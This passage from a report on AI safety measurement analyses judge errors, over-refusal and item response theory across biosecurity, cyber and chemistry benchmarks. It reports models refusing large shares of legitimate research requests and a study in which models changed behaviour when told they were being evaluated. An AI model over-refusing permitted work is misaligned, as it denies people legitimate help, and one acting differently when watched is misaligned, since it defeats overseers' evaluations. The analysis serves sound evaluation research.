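A negative rate is impossible. With those error rates, the judge would flag 37.9% of responses even if all were safe, yet it flagged only 18.65%. Every rate in the table is below 37.9%, as is the 35.7% for the most successful attack category. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result below zero means the error rates could not have produced the observed rate, for example because they come from data unlike the main study's.

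Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 19-point shortfall, since the margin of error on the 37.9% would be about 10 points even if only 100 of the 859 responses were safe. The judge must have had a far lower false-alarm rate in the main test than on the calibration set. As long as it flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, that rate can't have been much higher than 18.65% under attack, or 11.08% on plain requests.

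If the judge did catch 83.6% of unsafe responses, the true rate of them under attack could be anywhere from zero, if every flag was a false alarm, to 22%, if none was. Zero is very unlikely given how easily other testers have broken open models, but the published error rates don't rule it out.

Some versions of the correction would have hidden the problem. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, a study of antibody tests, replaces any negative estimate with zero. Doing that here would have replaced a clear warning with the apparent finding that no attack had ever worked.

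### Why the error rates did not carry over

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set and in the main test. Doctors have long known that this kind of assumption can fail. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe how a medical test's error rates depend on how many of the people tested are borderline cases. A pregnancy test looks more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most pregnancies are well advanced, than in the wider community, where some have only just begun.

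The same thing could happen to a judge. A judge that wrongly flags 38% of borderline safe answers but only 1% of flat refusals will have a false-alarm rate of 38% on a set with no refusals, and about 8% on a set where four in five of the safe answers are refusals. The calibration set came from only 15 seeds and 10 attacks, and may have had far more borderline answers than the main test.

In that case the 16.4% miss rate may not carry over either. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a test developed where a disease is common typically raises fewer false alarms where the disease is rare, but also misses more cases. It would therefore be unsafe to replace the 37.9% with a lower guess and keep the 16.4%.

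Some of the error may also come from the human labels. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88 out of 1. A single reviewer then labelled the other 819. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 responses, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. If MLCommons' single reviewer was less likely than most to call a response unsafe, some of the judge's "false alarms" were correct.

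Responses to attacks are hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly more accurate than chance. The sample included only responses that another judge had already flagged, so it left out obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. MLCommons' judge combines models, but the study found that combining judges did not solve the problem because they often made the same mistakes.

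### Errors that differ between hazards

A judge that errs at the same rate in every hazard makes the differences between hazards look smaller than they are. If its error rate varies by hazard, it can create a false difference or hide a real one. In the invented rates below, the judge catches 84% of unsafe answers in both hazards.

| | True rate, violence / sexual content | False alarms, violence / sexual content | Observed rate, violence / sexual content |
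|---|---|---|---|
| Judge creates a gap | 10% / 10% | 10% / 2% | 17.4% / 10.2% |
| Judge hides a gap | 5% / 15% | 10.6% / 2% | 14.3% / 14.3% |

Real judges make more errors in some categories than in others, as FAR.AI's did. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), an automated grader made 233 false alarms, 118 of them about violence, and missed 76 harmful answers, 34 of them sexual. Most of the false alarms came from safe text that used alarming words.

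That grader would overstate harm in violence and understate it in sexual content, the two hazards at opposite ends of the MLCommons table. MLCommons used a different judge, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. But a jailbreak that asks for a story could easily produce a harmless answer full of violent language. If the judge's false-alarm rate for Violent Crimes rose from near zero on plain requests to 10% under attack, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 15-point gap.

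The scoring rules also differ between hazards. Privacy and Sexual Content responses can't fail on Legitimization, so attacks that get a model to approve of something without explaining how to do it would raise the unsafe rate only in the other nine hazards. Privacy and Sexual Content have two of the three smallest gaps. The rules are stricter for Child Sexual Exploitation, where a fictional setting doesn't excuse a response.

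An overall accuracy figure would not show this. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three automated judges flagged similar shares of responses overall (14%, 17% and 20%), but each was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others. Choosing a different judge could change which hazard looks least protected while barely changing the overall rate.

The remedy is to measure the errors separately in each hazard and use them to correct that hazard's rate. Edwards and colleagues recommend this when comparing groups of patients, and Lee and colleagues suggest it for types of response that a judge may treat differently. To estimate a false-alarm rate of about 10% to within 4 points, people would have to label roughly 200 safe responses per hazard, or 2,200 in all, and MLCommons would need separate sets for plain and attacked responses.

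Using one set of error rates for everything takes less work but can distort results more than making no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology exam questions, where the judge was much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind.

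The correction magnifies any mismatch because it divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With MLCommons' published figures, this difference is 0.457, so if a hazard's false-alarm rate is one percentage point higher than the shared figure, the corrected rate can be wrong by about two percentage points.

### Grading against a reference model

MLCommons also grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model, the second-best small model on plain requests. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". Maple and colleagues intend the comparison to offset part of the error that the judge makes on every model.

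Dividing a model's unsafe-answer rate by the reference's cancels out the judge's misses if the judge catches the same share of unsafe answers from both and raises no false alarms. False alarms do not cancel, even when their rate is the same for both models. Suppose 8% of a model's answers and 2% of the reference's are unsafe. The true ratio is 4, so the grade should be "Poor". A judge that catches 84% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would report rates of 15.9% and 11.5%, a ratio of only 1.4, which earns a "Good".

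Subtraction, as in the Resilience Gap, handles shared false alarms better. If the judge's error rates are the same for plain and attacked responses, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. The measured gap is then too small, but the errors can't create a gap where none exists. Neither method removes errors that differ between models, hazards or attacks. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that such errors "may not cancel uniformly", and warn against reading the unsafe rates as precise.

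### What MLCommons will change and what it will withhold

Version 1.1 is due to have a new judge, more human labels and a proper procedure for settling disagreements. MLCommons also plans to cover more attacks and choose models and seeds more systematically. Maple and colleagues treat version 1.0 partly as a trial run to measure how much each part of the test adds to the variation in its results. They know that human labels varied more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who labelled it, so they want labelled responses from a wider range of models. They may also test whether a model refuses because it recognises the harm or because it recognises the jailbreak, which would help explain the negative gaps.

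Those changes should make the hazard rates more trustworthy, but the published rates still average over all eight models, so they can look even across hazards when no single model's rates are. If half the models were weak only on weapons and the other half only on hate, the two hazards could have the same average rate.

MLCommons withheld the hazard results for individual models because it could not yet give them reliable margins of error. It intends to publish them in later versions once it can, including for Child Sexual Exploitation, where child-safety experts said they would be useful. It expects to keep Indiscriminate Weapons pooled even then, because of the damage these weapons could do. Outsiders would therefore be unable to use the benchmark to check whether a particular model protects against weapons as well as against other harms.

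## Refusing legitimate work in biology, cyber and chemistry

The MLCommons rates count only unsafe answers, so a model can improve them by refusing more requests of every kind. The FAR.AI test has the same limitation. Claude Fable 5's safeguards held in every domain tested, but Anthropic was blocking almost all biology questions at the time, including harmless ones.

Suppose a developer's safeguards block many harmless biology questions but few harmless cyber questions. The biology safeguards will look stronger, even if they are no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. To detect this, a tester needs to measure both the share of harmful requests refused and the share of legitimate requests refused in each domain.

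### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory combines the two rates by modeling the safeguards as if they gave each request a danger score and refused everything above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than legitimate ones, but the scores overlap. In the simplest version, each group's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread.

Let *H* be the share of harmful requests refused and *F* the share of legitimate ones refused. Then

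sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(95%) is 1.64 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. A sensitivity of zero means the safeguards don't distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative criterion means the safeguards lean towards refusing.

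Take two invented domains:

| Domain | Harmful refused (*H*) | Legitimate refused (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| B | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

A test with only harmful requests would make A look safer, even though A's safeguards are worse at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. If the developer raised A's threshold until its safeguards wrongly refused only 5% of legitimate requests, as B's do, they would refuse just 60% of harmful ones. If the developer lowered B's threshold until its safeguards wrongly refused 40% of legitimate requests, they would refuse almost 99% of harmful ones.

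Someone worried only about weapons may still prefer A as it stands. Sensitivity helps explain a gap between domains, but the refusal rate is still needed. A developer can move a classifier's threshold by changing one setting, whereas improving its recognition usually takes new training data or a better model.

Estimating sensitivity also takes a lot of data. With 100 requests of each kind per domain, the 95% interval for the difference between A and B runs from about −0.1 to 1.3, so B's advantage could be due to chance. With 400 of each kind, it runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes *d′* infinite, so testers have to adjust the rate slightly before calculating *d′*.

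### Sensitivity in real models

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) published rates that allow this calculation for biology. They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks. One version involves a harmless human protein, another involves a protein from a serious pathogen, and the third, which they call dual-use, involves a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. They ran each prompt five times on 19 models.

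The table treats the dual-use prompts as harmful and those about human proteins as legitimate:

| Model | Dual-use refused | Harmless refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 2.79 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.1% | 4.3% | 1.52 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.96 | −0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.82 | 1.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.30 | −1.52 |

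Of the five models, Kimi refuses the most dual-use prompts, but mainly because it refuses nearly everything. Grok refuses fewer dual-use prompts and is much better at telling them apart from harmless ones.

Weidener and colleagues use a simpler measure, Youden's *J*, which is *H* − *F*. It fell from 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.23 for Opus 4.7 because refusals of harmless prompts rose from 33% to 77%, while both versions refused every dual-use prompt. They call this a regression in calibration, and it is clearly worse for researchers. But it doesn't show that Opus became worse at recognising danger, because *J* can also fall when only the threshold for refusing changes.

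If we count Opus 4.5's perfect score as 99.8%, its *d′* is about 3.3. Lowering the threshold until it refused 77% of harmless prompts would raise its dual-use refusal rate to 99.997%. With 235 attempts, that rate would be indistinguishable from the Opus 4.7 result.

The results also depend on what counts as harmful. One dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim, and Gemini refused 96% of them. Using these instead of the dual-use prompts as the harmful set raises Gemini's *d′* from 0.8 to 3.5, with the same harmless prompts.

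A refusal can be hard to define. Gemini partly complied with 64% of the dual-use prompts, leaving out parts of the answer or adding caveats. These responses all appear as answered in the table.

### When legitimate tasks look more dangerous

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can find a hazard that the wording of a task doesn't reveal. Of their 107 tasks, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research, and 46 are fictional "red-team" tasks with a hidden hazard, usually in an attached data file. They ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that lets the model read files and use tools.

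The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, so their *d′* is negative. The configuration that refused 74% of routine tasks refused at most 62% of red-team tasks, so its *d′* is at most −0.34. The one that refused 1% of red-team tasks refused at least 7% of routine tasks, so its *d′* is at most −0.85.

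The negative sensitivity here results largely from the choice of tasks. On ordinary requests it would be alarming, because reversing every decision would improve the safeguards. But many of these routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen", and the red-team tasks avoid them. One routine task names a cobra toxin and asks for peptides that bind to it, as in antivenom research. One red-team task asks for help producing the protein in an attached file, without mentioning that it is toxic. A filter that reacts to such words would tend to block the first task and allow the second.

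The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the configurations. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. General strictness would produce the same correlation, because a stricter configuration refuses more of everything. Either way, the configurations seem to differ much more in criterion than in sensitivity.

Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which can block a task before the model has examined the data. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused only 4%. When the team asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, the share of red-team tasks that GPT-5.5 and Grok caught rose slightly, from 13% to between 14.5% and 19.6%. The filters left few of the models' decisions to measure.

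A later result suggests that leaving refusals to the model can work. LatchBio, which helped build the benchmark, found that Grok 4.6 was the only model it had tested that refused more than half of the red-team tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones, so its *d′* must be above zero. The model itself detected, for example, when a file didn't match its label. Llama Guard 4, the open classifier that caught the most hazards in LatchBio's earlier test, had a *d′* of about 0.6 on part of the same benchmark.

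Wintermute and colleagues include routine tasks to measure how strict a safeguard is. They don't regard every refusal of these tasks as a mistake, and they expect a public chatbot to be stricter than a service for verified scientists.

### Three tiers of biology

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, make the intended line explicit. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts in three tiers:

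- 249 prompts cover the topics with the highest risk, such as getting past DNA-synthesis screening. Models should refuse these for nearly everyone.
- 149 cover dual-use research. Models should refuse these for the general public but answer them for verified scientists.
- 144 cover harmless biology, and models should always answer them. Of these, 60 are close to the boundary, such as questions about the history of bioweapons programmes.

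Each of 52 models received every prompt ten times, without jailbreaks. Refusal rates in the first two tiers ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, which gives it a *d′* of about 2.5. Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of the hazardous prompts and answered between 95.3% and 97.8% of the harmless ones, for a *d′* between 2.5 and 2.9. It was probably at least as good as Sonnet at telling the two apart, even though its refusal rate on hazardous prompts was 16 points lower.

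Sonnet's wrong refusals were concentrated near the boundary. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes them to misjudging borderline risk rather than to a blanket refusal of biology. This pattern is good for students, but it makes the wrong-refusal rate depend heavily on the mix of questions. If all of Sonnet's wrong refusals were among the 60 boundary prompts, it refused 57% of those and none of the other legitimate prompts. A tester who used only boundary prompts would then calculate a *d′* of 1.6, while one who left them out would find almost perfect discrimination.

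Refusal rates also depend on the type of task. Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused 10% of harmless tasks on predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those on designing enzymes. A fair comparison of biology with cyber would require legitimate requests that are equally close to harmful ones in both domains, and there is no obvious way to measure that closeness.

The hazardous prompts raise a similar problem. A model that refused everything in the highest-risk tier and answered all the dual-use research would score 63%, because 249 of the 398 hazardous prompts are in that tier. Marshall and colleagues recommend this behavior for a service used only by verified scientists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's score as 64.6%, the second-highest of 13 models. A reader can't tell from this figure alone whether Beam refuses mainly the worst requests or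 answers about a third of every kind.

A single theme in the highest-risk tier accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Marshall and colleagues call it a blind spot and withhold its name. The models' ten developers may well have overlooked the danger and so not trained their models to refuse these prompts, but some may have considered the topic and decided that it was safe to discuss.

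### Safeguards that change after release

Developers can also change what a model refuses after release. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, with little change in its answers to harmless ones. Blocks by Google's system accounted for none of its refusals in the first test and almost all of them in the second. The biology filter that FAR.AI measured in June and July may therefore have been only weeks old. Between Marshall and colleagues' two tests, refusals of hazardous prompts fell by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20.

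SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. According to its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November. It refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts both times.

In signal detection terms, *d′* rose from 2.0 to 2.5 if hazardous refusals stayed at exactly 99%. If Anthropic had only relaxed the threshold, leaving *d′* at 2.0, hazardous refusals would have fallen to about 96.7%, a drop of roughly nine prompts, which is enough to show up in the score. So Anthropic probably made the classifier better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The estimate is sensitive to small errors, though, because near 99% a change of half a percentage point in the refusal rate changes *d′* by about 0.2.

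Grok 4.7 looks more like a case of a relaxed threshold. After early October, its refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered rose slightly, staying between 97% and 99%. If its wrong refusals fell from 3% to 1%, its *d′* rose only from 3.1 to 3.2. SecureBio attributes the changes in both models to blocks by the companies' systems.

A tester who measures biology in October and cyber in November could mistake the effect of such an update for a difference between domains. Testing all the domains within a day or two would greatly reduce that risk.

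### Where the line runs in cyber

Cyber has no short list of forbidden topics like BioTIER's, because attackers and defenders ask for much of the same help, from finding a weakness in code to writing an exploit for it.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which of these requests a model should refuse. Experts rate each request on five properties: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A developer then turns the ratings into refusal rules.

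The ratings ignore the user's stated purpose, because an attacker can lie about it. Three frontier models refused a request with one introduction and complied when the same request had a different one. If testers give harmful requests openly malicious introductions and legitimate requests innocent ones, their results may therefore reflect how a model responds to the introductions rather than the requests.

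The framework can distinguish between requests that older classifications treat alike. In one pair, a user asks how to make a program start automatically, either on a Windows computer or on a Cisco network device. Three established frameworks for describing attacks put both requests in one category, but the experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and rarer among legitimate users.

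The developer's rules still determine whether a model should answer the Windows request. The strictest example policy allows only low-risk requests with at least a moderate benefit to defenders. The experts rated the benefit of both requests as negligible, so this policy rules out both. A looser policy could allow the Windows request, and a tester who followed it would count a refusal under the strict policy as over-refusal.

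The experts also disagreed on how much skill one task required, and their estimates of how often legitimate users make a request depended on where they had worked. Linder and colleagues recommend combining several people's ratings and using real traffic data to estimate frequency. They didn't measure refusal rates, so their framework can help a tester label cyber requests but provides no *d′* to compare with biology. Irregular, the security company behind most of the work, also warns in its summary, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, that an attacker can split a harmful job into requests that each look harmless.

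### Benign twins in FORTRESS

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a benign prompt on a similar subject. An adversarial prompt might ask for a retelling of a famous robbery in which the thieves defeat modern security systems, while the benign one asks only for the history. The benchmark covers weapons, political violence and crime, but it leaves out offensive cyber operations, partly because Knight and colleagues found it hard to set an objective risk threshold for them.

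For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain. The risk score is the average share answered "yes". The over-refusal score is the percentage of benign prompts refused. Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public leaderboard, lists both scores:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
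| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.61 | 2.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Ranking models by risk alone would hide differences in how often they refuse benign prompts, as a comparison of older models shows. The margins of error on the risk scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 overlap, but Sonnet refuses almost three times as many benign prompts. Haiku poses about as much risk as Opus 4 but refuses five times as many benign prompts.

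The risk score can't simply replace *H* in the formula because it isn't a refusal rate. For example, an answer that meets half of the experts' criteria doesn't count as half a refusal. The twin prompts also differ in more than harm, because only the adversarial ones use jailbreak tactics. A model could therefore score well by detecting those tactics without assessing the danger.

The pairs are also too few for a close comparison between domains. The public set has 37 adversarial prompts on chemical weapons and 30 on biological weapons. A model that refused one of 30 benign biology twins would have an over-refusal rate of 3.3%. Refusing three would raise the rate to 10% and lower *d′* by about 0.55, even if the model handled harmful requests the same way.

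### Chemistry questions with two uses

In chemistry, the same question can come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark of 600 such questions. Scale AI built it with advice from a US government centre for AI standards and tested more than 30 models on it.

The models often identified questions as dual-use but gave substantive answers in most cases. Whether a model identified the risk was only weakly related to whether it refused. The models' ratings of how serious the risk was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. The answers could also be useful. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks when working alone and 48% with a model's help.

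A low refusal rate on DualChem could mean that chemistry safeguards are weak, or that developers chose to answer ambiguous questions. The refusal rate can't distinguish these explanations, because the benchmark doesn't divide the questions into harmful and legitimate ones. If a student and a poisoner send the same words, any rule based on the words alone treats them the same way, so its *d′* is zero. Better classifiers wouldn't help, because the developer would need to know more about the user, for example through account-level controls.

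Some chemistry requests are easier to sort because the danger depends on the substance. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) audits the help that 22 models give with making, preparing or obtaining 100 compounds from a risk group and 200 reference compounds. A design like this could provide both *H* and *F* if developers intend their models to discuss the reference compounds.

### How a disputed line can look like a weak safeguard

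Suppose a tester writes 100 requests in biology and 100 in cyber, and labels them all harmful. The developer agrees about the biology requests but considers 30 of the cyber requests normal work for defenders, so it trains the model to answer them. In both domains, the model refuses 95% of the requests the developer considers harmful and wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate ones.

The tester finds that the model refuses 95% of harmful biology requests but only 68% of harmful cyber requests (95% of the 70 agreed ones and 5% of the 30 disputed ones). The measured *d′* is 3.3 in biology and 2.1 in cyber, even though the model carries out the developer's policy equally well in both domains. Adding legitimate requests to the test doesn't solve this problem, because the dispute is over which requests are harmful and which are legitimate.

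If the tester is right that those 30 requests are dangerous, the developer should change its policy, because a stronger classifier trained on the same policy would still let them through.

A tester can separate the two problems by asking several experts to label each request without seeing the model's answer, and checking the labels against the developer's published policy. The tester calculates *H* from the requests that all the experts consider harmful and *F* from those they all consider legitimate, and reports refusals of the disputed requests separately in each domain. In the example, *d′* would be 3.3 in both domains, and the 30 disputed cyber requests would appear as a difference in policy.

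Discarding the disputed requests altogether would be a mistake, particularly in chemistry and explosives, where FAR.AI's experts disagreed most. The remaining requests would be the easiest to classify, so *d′* would be higher than it is in everyday use. This inflation would be largest in the domains with the most disputes, which could make uneven safeguards look even.

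## What 192 models show about a single safety score

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods for scoring exams, can also distinguish strong safeguards in one domain from general strictness. It jointly estimates each model's overall safety and each request's difficulty from the full record of which models handled which requests safely.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. A single underlying safety quality explained less than half of the variation between models.

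### How the method scores a model

The study uses the two-parameter model:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

P(safe) is the chance that a language model gives the response the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal. The model's safety score is θ, on a scale where the average model is near 0 and most fall between −2 and 2. The request's difficulty is *b*, and a model whose θ equals *b* has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply that chance rises as θ passes *b*.

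For example, an invented request might have *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 2. A strict model with θ = 1.5 responds safely 88% of the time, because 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88. A lenient model with θ = −0.5 does so 12% of the time. If *a* were only 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%, and the request would be much less useful for telling the two models apart.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed requests that every model refused or that no model refused, because these cannot show differences between models. They also removed answers that the judges failed to score, which left 5,067 of the original 5,255 requests. They sent each request to each model once, so the study measures everyday behaviour more than resistance to an attacker who keeps trying.

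The method estimates each request's difficulty from the models' own answers, so difficulty is relative to the models in the study. If every model handles cyber requests badly, the method will treat those requests as difficult, and no model's θ will look low. The method can therefore show that one model is weaker in cyber than its overall standing predicts, but not that cyber safeguards are weak across the whole industry.

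### Three underlying qualities

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying qualities, or factors, that could produce the correlations between the eight sets of scores. This part of the study used the 134 models that had a valid score on every request.

One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of error, was 0.32, whereas a close fit is below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team named the three after the benchmarks that went with each:

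| Factor | Benchmark | What it rewards | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
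| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity score |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling health requests safely | Phrase matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlated at 0.89, so a model's result on one largely predicts its result on the other. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard scores, at between −0.67 and −0.77, meaning that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found the same pattern.

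The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Some of the statistical criteria favoured two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard the robust conclusion as being that there are at least two.

The factors also closely match the type of judge. Language models scored all four strictness benchmarks, while phrase matching scored both contextual-harm benchmarks. AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests, so one would expect it to group with HarmBench rather than with a set of health questions. If phrase matching makes the same mistakes on AdvBench and the health questions, those mistakes could account for part of the 0.58 correlation between them. Scoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would test this.

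### How strictness changes the size of a gap

General strictness can make a model look strong in a domain where it has no special protection. It can also change how even the model looks. Suppose two models have no particular strength in either biology or chemistry, but the chemistry requests in a test are harder to handle safely (*b* = 1, compared with *b* = −1 for biology, with *a* = 1 for both):

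| Model | θ | Biology refused | Chemistry refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Very strict | 4 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The strict model looks far more even, although the two differ only in overall strictness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test whether biology, chemistry and cyber form separate factors. Their factors group whole benchmarks, and the paper and its appendices do not break down the results by harm category. The study shows that strictness explains much of the difference between models on these benchmarks, but it does not measure how much strictness explains the difference between domains.

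### Harm domains within HarmBench

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They analysed 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench requests, of which 56 concern chemical or biological harm and 67 concern cybercrime. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked how well different statistical models predicted them.

The best version with one underlying quality gave the hidden answers a typical probability of 72%. A version with a separate quality for each of seven harm domains gave them 77%. A simpler version also reached 77% by ignoring harm domains and sorting requests into direct requests, requests with added context and requests for copyrighted text. The form of a request may therefore matter about as much as its subject.

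Models that were strict in one domain were usually strict in the others. Outside copyright, the correlations between domains were often between 0.65 and 0.85. With a correlation of 0.75, a model one standard deviation stricter than average on cybercrime would, on average, be 0.75 standard deviations stricter than average on chemical and biological harm. Individual models would typically differ from that prediction by about 0.66 standard deviations, so a model's safeguards could still be quite uneven across domains.

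Copyright accounts for an unknown part of the seven-domain version's advantage. Copyright's correlations with the other domains were lower, at 0.34 to 0.64, probably because reproducing a song depends on whether the model has memorised it. Stewart and colleagues excluded copyright when they repeated the comparison of direct and contextual requests, but they did not repeat the comparison of harm domains this way. HarmBench also puts chemistry and biology in one category, so the analysis could not detect a gap between them.

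A domain score can also depend on what a model knows. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analyzed 100 models across 16 benchmarks and found two main qualities, safety and general reasoning. One benchmark, WMDP, tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models with stronger general reasoning got lower safety scores on it, because it counts failing to give the dangerous answer as safe. On a test like this, a model could look safer in chemistry than in cyber just because it knows less chemistry.

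### Finding an unusual pattern of answers

Two models with the same θ can have different patterns of answers. A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely a model's pattern is, given its θ. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that examiners in education use such statistics to look for fraud. A candidate who fails easy questions but answers the hardest ones correctly may have seen some of the answers in advance.

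A common version is *l*_z. It starts with the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the fitted model gave to the actual answers:

*l*_z = (actual log-likelihood − expected log-likelihood) / standard deviation

Suppose a model's θ implies a 90% chance of refusing each of ten easy requests and a 10% chance of refusing each of ten hard ones. If it refuses nine easy requests and one hard one, *l*_z is 0. If it refuses seven easy requests and three hard ones, it still refuses ten in total, but *l*_z falls to −3.0.

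Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether *l*_z could detect models that change their behaviour during an evaluation. Using 196 HarmBench requests, they told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The extra caution applied to every request, only to requests in the model's weakest harm category, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase. The team flagged a run if its *l*_z was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that also flags 10% of ordinary models.

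| Where the extra caution applied | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| The model's weakest harm category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

A model that becomes more cautious in every category looks like an ordinary strict model, so person-fit often misses it. Extra caution in one category raised a model's overall standing by only 0.24 to 0.35, but produced a combination of answers that few ordinary models give.

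A developer that adds a filter for just one domain could produce a similar combination, so *l*_z might also flag a model with lopsided safeguards. The statistic does not identify the domain responsible, but an auditor could find it by comparing actual with expected refusals in each domain. Suppose a model tested on biology and cyber is expected, given its standing, to refuse 30 of 40 requests in each domain, but it refuses 38 in biology and 22 in cyber. The total is as expected, but each domain is off by eight refusals, or about three standard deviations.

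However, person-fit detects departures from the usual pattern, which may be uneven. *l*_z flagged most of the runs with extra caution in a model's weakest category, even though that caution could make the model's safeguards more even. If most developers protect biology best, a model that does the same will look normal, while one that protects cyber as well as biology may look suspicious.

The statistic can also flag weak models more often. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), which applied person-fit to medical questions, found more anomalous patterns in topics where a model had low ability. An auditor should therefore treat a flag as a reason to examine the domains, not as proof of a gap.

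### Estimating general and domain strength together

Auditors can also build harm domains into the statistical model from the start. Multidimensional item response theory gives each language model several standings instead of one, as in the seven-domain analysis of HarmBench. A bifactor model gives it one general standing and an additional score for each domain. For a request in domain *k*,

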